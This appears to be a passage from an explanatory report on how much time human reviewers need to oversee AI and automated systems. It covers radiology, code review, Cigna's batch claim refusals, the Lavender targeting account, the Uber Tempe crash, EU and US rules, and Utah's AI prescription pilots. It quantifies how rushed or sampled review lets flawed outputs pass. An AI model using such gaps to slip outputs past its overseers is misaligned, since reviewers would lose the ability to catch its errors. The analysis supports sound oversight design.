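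Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling the hours every examiner gets per application would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 points, which would mean 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. With a fixed budget, it would also lengthen the queue. In a rough calculation, they found that giving every examiner the GS-7 time allowance would save more in later lawsuits than it would cost in salaries.

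For AI oversight, the default decision when time runs out matters as much as the time allowed for review. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to approve the application. Besanson's rule of refusing late purchase orders sets the opposite default, so a shortage of time would lead to lost orders instead of bad ones.

### Radiologists at normal and double speed

The patent study has no independent record of which applications deserved refusal, but in radiology, researchers can count the findings a reader missed. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at twice that speed. According to Health Imaging, they were attending (fully qualified) radiologists and received randomly assigned sets of 12 scans.

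The five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried. If the cases are independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because 12 readings by one person are less informative than one reading each by 12 people. We also can't tell from misses alone whether the hurried radiologists saw less or became more willing to call a scan normal.

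Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an average workload. Longer sessions would also help, because in an older experiment nearly all radiologists managed to report in half their usual time but said they couldn't have kept it up.

Muroff and Berlin (2019), in *Speed Versus Interpretation Accuracy*, concluded that nobody had established a credible relationship between reading speed and accuracy. One of their reasons, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, is that many studies rest on a few radiologists reading a few scans. That is a fair criticism of a study with five participants and a reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it is not evidence that doubling the speed is safe.

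Hospital records seem to support the sceptics. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared scans whose reports contained discrepancies with control scans. Radiologists had spent 25.8 minutes on the CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the controls. But there were only 27 CT scans and reading times varied widely, so the true difference could be eight or nine minutes in either direction. Similar times could also mean that radiologists hadn't spent enough extra time on the hard scans, a problem that applies to any log that mixes easy and hard items.

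Records of whole shifts point the other way. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read 46.6 brain, head and neck examinations on average in shifts with an error and 34.1 in shifts without one. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a longer list contains more chances to make a mistake. If the error rate per examination were constant and errors were rare, the expected averages would be:

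average size of shifts with an error = average size of all shifts + variance / average size of all shifts

Shifts averaged about 34 examinations, and a standard deviation of 21 would produce the whole gap without any effect of hurry, because busier shifts offer more chances for error. The types of error are more informative. Shifts in which a radiologist failed to see something averaged 49.5 examinations, compared with 43.3 for shifts in which the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Both groups are shifts with errors, so the number of chances alone doesn't explain this difference. It fits the idea that busy radiologists look less thoroughly, although busy shifts may also involve different patients.

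AI can reduce this workload without making anyone read faster. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system scored the images and most needed only one reader. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.0 with ordinary screening. A 2026 follow-up also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. When these were included, screening with AI had found 81% of cancers, compared with 74% without it.

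The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of better-directed attention from the benefit of the marks. The trial also didn't set the time for each reading. Its results support using a good filter to decide whose images get a second reading, but they aren't evidence that a radiologist can safely halve the time spent on one image.

### Lines of code per hour

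In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, written under the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their own time and defects. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. At 200 lines an hour, the median change at the company that He and colleagues followed, which was 61 lines, would take 18 minutes to review.

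AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports data from industry and recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines of code an hour. It also recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, because reviewers find fewer defects per line in larger changes.

These figures are weaker evidence than the patent study, since nobody set the reviewers' speed and finding defects also slows people down. Suppose a reviewer reads a 300-line file in 36 minutes and needs six more minutes to write up each defect. The reviewer's speed is 500 lines an hour if the file is clean, but 300 if it has four defects, because the review then takes an hour. The slower review looks more effective on a chart, although the reviewer read both files with equal care.

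The number of defects found per thousand lines also doesn't measure what share of the defects a reviewer caught. A reviewer who finds 10 defects in bad code may have missed another 20, while one who finds a single defect in good code may have found them all. Kemerer and Paulk addressed some of these problems by comparing defects found with defects remaining and by controlling for several other influences. But their programmers were reviewing their own code and already knew what it was meant to do.

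Conley summarises a study in which reviewers took widely varying times over the same code, with no clear explanation. A company could run a controlled test of review speed by planting known defects in identical changes and assigning some reviewers 200 lines an hour and others 600.

### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

The other evidence comes from journalists, courts and accident investigators. A case can show that a kind of review fails and, if the records are good, how. It can't show how often, because investigators arrive after a complaint or an accident and nobody counts the reviews that went well. Lack of time may also be only one cause of a failure. More time helps only if reviewers have the information to recognise a flaw, a reason to search for it and the authority to act on it.

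In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report relied on internal documents and interviews with former staff. A program called PxDx flagged claims in which the procedure didn't match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

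Cigna (2023) called such coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to speed up payments. In a longer reply, the company says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after patients have received treatment, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor's office can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Cigna also says that PxDx is simple code matching rather than AI and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. It does not say in the reply how long the doctors spend on a refusal.

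Doctors had far too little time to review the claims, and the shortage seems to have been part of the design. Reviewing 300,000 refusals at five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, told ProPublica that checking a cheap claim could cost more than paying it, and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna disputes that it profits from refusals, but avoiding the expense of reviews would also be a motive.

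The doctors also lacked information. They had only a list of mismatched codes, so even with a minute for each claim they could not have known why a patient needed the test. Monthly scorecards recorded how many cases each doctor had handled, and on that measure doctors gained nothing by stopping to investigate one.

None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica's main example is a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that this example doesn't prove wrongdoing, although its author has little doubt that Cigna refuses some claims it should pay. The number of appeals is not a good measure of wrong refusals either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. To measure the error rate, someone would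 have to draw a random sample of refusals and examine the full files.

Patients sued, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that when an insurance plan promises a decision by a medical director, an algorithm's decision doesn't qualify merely because a director "pushes the button". At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about the 1.2 seconds. It did find, based on Cigna's evidence, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still taking testimony in August 2026, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

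### Twenty seconds per target

Unlike a mistaken refusal to pay, a mistaken air strike can't be corrected months later. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people.

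The Washington Times (2024) notes that the account rests on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing and called the human role a "rubber stamp". Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. They reportedly did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice.

The army disputes this account. In its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence. The Conversation quotes the army's requirement that analysts "conduct independent examinations" of whether a target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army also rejects outright the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

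The two accounts don't contradict each other on every point, because a requirement to examine each target could exist alongside a practice of approving it in 20 seconds. Fortune could not verify the officers' statements. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Logs of how long analysts spent, which files they opened and how many targets they rejected would settle much of the dispute.

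If the officers' account is accurate, spending more seconds on the same check would have achieved little. They put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, so it would have wrongly marked roughly 3,700 of 37,000 people. Checking that a target is male can't show whether the system has mistaken a man for a militant. To find that out, an officer would have to examine the underlying intelligence, which may also be unreliable. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

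The officers also describe a motive to approve targets. One, quoted by Ynet, said superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or eight weeks for 20 full-time analysts. An army could find those hours, but under such pressure it might use them to approve more targets instead of examining each one longer. The officers do seem to have had formal authority, since the strike needed an officer's approval.

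### The last seconds in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, so this was a case of live monitoring. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
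| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system first detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| Until about 1.5 seconds before | It keeps changing the classification and fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to limit false alarms |
| 0.2 seconds before | It begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
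| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Nobody could have responded usefully to 0.2 seconds of warning. When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was some 110 metres from her and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds to react, the average in the takeover experiments, would have travelled about 53 metres before acting and roughly 28 more while stopping on a dry road. An alarm at first detection could therefore have given the driver enough time to stop. But an alarm for every object the system couldn't classify might have sounded so often that operators ignored it.

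The operator could see the road and had full authority to brake without waiting for an alarm. The investigators found that she had spent much of the drive looking down at a television show streaming on a phone, and had looked up only about a second before the impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They considered her distraction typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

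Uber had made that tendency more dangerous by reducing the crew from two people to one several months earlier. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, so the company could also have checked on them without time pressure, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Reviewing a few recordings each week could not have stopped a car that was about to crash, but it might have revealed that operators were looking at their phones, early enough for Uber to retrain them or put a second person back in the car.

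## What laws and regulators require about time for review

Few laws set a minimum time for reviewing an AI system's output. The main European and American rules instead list what a reviewer must be able to do, or limit how long the affected person waits for an answer. A limit on waiting can shorten reviews, because a company with too few reviewers has to rush them to meet the deadline.

Lawmakers can regulate a reviewer's pace directly. Under US rules for medical laboratories, a person who screens slides of cells for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. This allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, and the screener can spend longer on a hard one. By comparison, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, a rate of 100 claims in two minutes.

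### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

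The list doesn't mention time, although most of these abilities depend on it. An employee who gets ten seconds per job application is formally allowed to override the system's ranking, but doesn't have time to read the application and so can't sensibly decide when to do so. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system under such a workload. It is unclear whether a court would agree, because the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

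Another difficulty is that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets the workload. Article 14 partly addresses this by letting the provider identify measures for the deployer to take. A provider could state in its instructions that one person should review at most 20 applications an hour, and Article 26 would oblige the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary support", which could include enough time, but the Act doesn't define the term.

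The requirement on automation bias is also weak, since a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight, including this awareness, as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. One option is to plant errors and compare the share that overseers catch at their normal workload with the share they catch when they have no time limit. If they caught 60% with no time limit but only 30% at their normal workload, that would show that the workload prevents effective oversight. Time pressure raises overreliance in some tasks and not in others, so such a test would probably be more useful than one legal minimum review time for every system.

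The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second person follows the first, both will confirm 20%.

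Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, weakens this safeguard. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it allows one of the two people to be the system's own operator. It also warns against unnecessary burden or delay, so it addresses the risk that the check takes too long. Article 12 requires these systems to log when each use starts and ends and who verified a match, but not how long each verification took. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

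Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it just before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendment did not change Article 14's wording.

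### When human involvement is too slight to count

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Many lawyers read the article as requiring what Baum and Laux call a gate, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch. A company can therefore avoid Article 22 by involving a person in each decision, which raises the question of how much that person has to do.

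Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement in a decision must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. Routinely applying an automatically generated profile without influencing the result doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The guidelines set no minimum time, but the duty to consider all the data implies one. If a file takes four minutes to read, a person who approves the decision after 20 seconds can't have considered all of it. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance is more explicit, mentioning that time pressure can affect a reviewer's judgement.

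The EU's Court of Justice has focused on how much the automated result influences the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

Frequent agreement between reviewers and an AI system does not show whether the reviewers are checking its outputs carefully, because even a perfect reviewer accepts most outputs when most are sound. A regulator would need to know what reviewers do with the flawed ones.

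Dutch judges looked more closely at the reviewers in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's statement that two employees had to agree on each closure. The court of appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic, and had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. Requiring two employees to agree is therefore not enough if the company can't show what they did.

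Where an exception allows a fully automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result after the decision is made. The company has a month to respond and can extend that by two months for complex or numerous requests. This gives reviewers plenty of time to deliberate, but a driver who loses three months' income while waiting may not be able to recover from the loss.

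### Two weeks for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a shorter deadline for companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the company must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

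This deadline limits how long workers wait for a review, but it doesn't guarantee reviewers any time to deliberate. If 2,000 workers request reviews in two weeks and the company has two reviewers with 70 working hours each, the reviewers can spend an average of 4.2 minutes on each case.

The directive also requires companies to have enough staff for effective oversight, which should stop them from rushing reviews to meet the deadline, but it doesn't specify how many. It protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding the system. This protection could matter as much as extra time, because reviewers who fear punishment for disagreeing have little reason to look for errors.

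### Urgent medical decisions

US medical device law connects time and review more directly. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

In guidance from September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption. It argued that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have enough time to consider other information. Software that suggests treatments for a chronic illness could therefore qualify for the exemption, but an alarm for an imminent stroke could not.

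The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It now generally doesn't enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify for the exemption.

The exclusion can move scrutiny to an earlier stage, by requiring the manufacturer to satisfy the FDA before selling the software, but it doesn't give the doctor more time. Earlier scrutiny is sensible for a stroke alarm, because a slow review of each alert could harm the patient. The FDA's claim about automation bias has mixed support, since a countdown did not measurably change how often pathologists followed wrong advice. But the exclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even a doctor with no bias can't catch an error that takes ten minutes to find if the decision is due in two.

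### Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The company, Nolla Health, uses a questionnaire and a face scan to choose from preapproved topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a plan with three stages of physician review. The company's description of the stages, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs in some details from the one in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

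| Stage | Company's description | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | A physician approves every prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

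The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. These conditions govern how many prescriptions physicians review and how soon, but not how long they spend on each one.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company's safety protocol binding for 12 months, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company may not disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement can relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The federal exemption for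 decision support would fit poorly from the second stage onwards, because patients then receive prescriptions before any physician has examined the basis for them.

### Evidence for moving to the next stage

If no serious adverse events occurred in the first stage, that would show little about how safe the AI is on its own, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it. Counting the prescriptions that physicians changed or blocked, and rating the harm each could have caused, would be more informative. Utah already does something similar in an earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that reviewers analyse each disagreement between the system and a physician and score its risk.

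If physicians examine 100 prescriptions and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they examine 500 and find none, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, assuming that they miss nothing. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, that would still allow up to six dangerous ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Most skin irritation clears up when the patient stops the treatment, but some topical acne drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy.

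The 95% agreement target is also imprecise with so few patients. If physicians would accept 92% of a system's recommendations in the long run, it has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they would accept 96%, it has about a 21% chance of falling short. The target counts all disagreements equally, so a preference for a different cream weighs as much as an overlooked allergy.

Overreliance can also inflate the agreement rate. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If 10% of the recommendations were flawed and clinicians noticed only 40% of the flaws, they would still agree with 96%. Independent review keeps two physicians from copying each other, but both could still follow the AI. The company could reduce this risk by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

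Results from the earlier pilot show that reviewing decisions before they take effect can make a difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would disagree with six or seven recommended renewals in every 100 cases. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. A 91% agreement rate would miss Nolla's target, although renewing a prescription is a different task from issuing a new one.

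Utah's medical licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Office of AI Policy declined to suspend the pilot and noted that physicians were overseeing the current phase. That is a reasonable defence of the current phase, but not of the later ones, in which the physician's review comes after the prescription.

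The right number of cases also depends on how varied they are. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for Doctronic's first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. The system covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average only 1.3 cases per drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a threshold of 250 renewals for each drug class, which would give much better evidence about less common drugs.

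The state would also need to know how quickly physicians can correct a mistake before it relies on after-the-fact review. With weekly review, a patient could use the wrong treatment for seven days before anyone looks at the case, and the physician must then reach the patient. The company could measure how long it takes to reach patients by sending them test messages in the first stage and recording how soon they respond.

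### What a 10% sample misses

Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and a physician reviews a random 100 of them. For the last column, suppose also that the physician recognises 60% of the flawed prescriptions in the sample.

| Share flawed | Flawed prescriptions | Average number outside the sample | Chance that the sample contains none | Chance that the physician finds none |
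|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4.5 | 59% | 73% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 35% | 54% |
| 3% | 30 | 27 | 4% | 15% |

A random 10% sample leaves an average of 90% of the flawed prescriptions unexamined, so it offers individual patients little protection. Its main use is to reveal that the system has a problem. If 1% of prescriptions are flawed, the physician must review 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed prescription. At this rate, that takes three months. If the physician recognises only 60% of flaws, a 95% chance of recognising at least one requires 498 reviews, which take five months.

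Rarer flaws could go unnoticed for the whole pilot. The third stage can last about nine months at most, and the physician would review about 900 prescriptions in that time. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the sample has only about a 60% chance of including one.

Reviewing the sample weekly instead of monthly would let physicians learn of the flaws in it sooner, but it would not reduce the number of flaws outside it. The extra review of side effects and escalations should help more when harm is visible. It would help less if a patient's rash isn't acne and the treatment doesn't work, since the patient may just stop using the app.

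The state could also direct some of the sample towards risky cases, as the US laboratory rules do for cervical screening. They require a second person to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the first screener called negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. The laboratory must finish this check before it reports the results of those cases, so unlike Utah's sample, the check can catch errors before they reach patients.

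### Waiting periods for whole models

Governments and AI companies are also considering holding entire models for review. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, though an October Lawfare analysis described the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. His proposal addresses effects inside the company, which can begin well before a public release. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. That objection is a reason to examine who writes the rules and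 who would be harmed by waiting, but it doesn't settle how long a review should take. To choose between 30 and 90 days, regulators would need to know how many serious problems evaluators find only in the second and third months.
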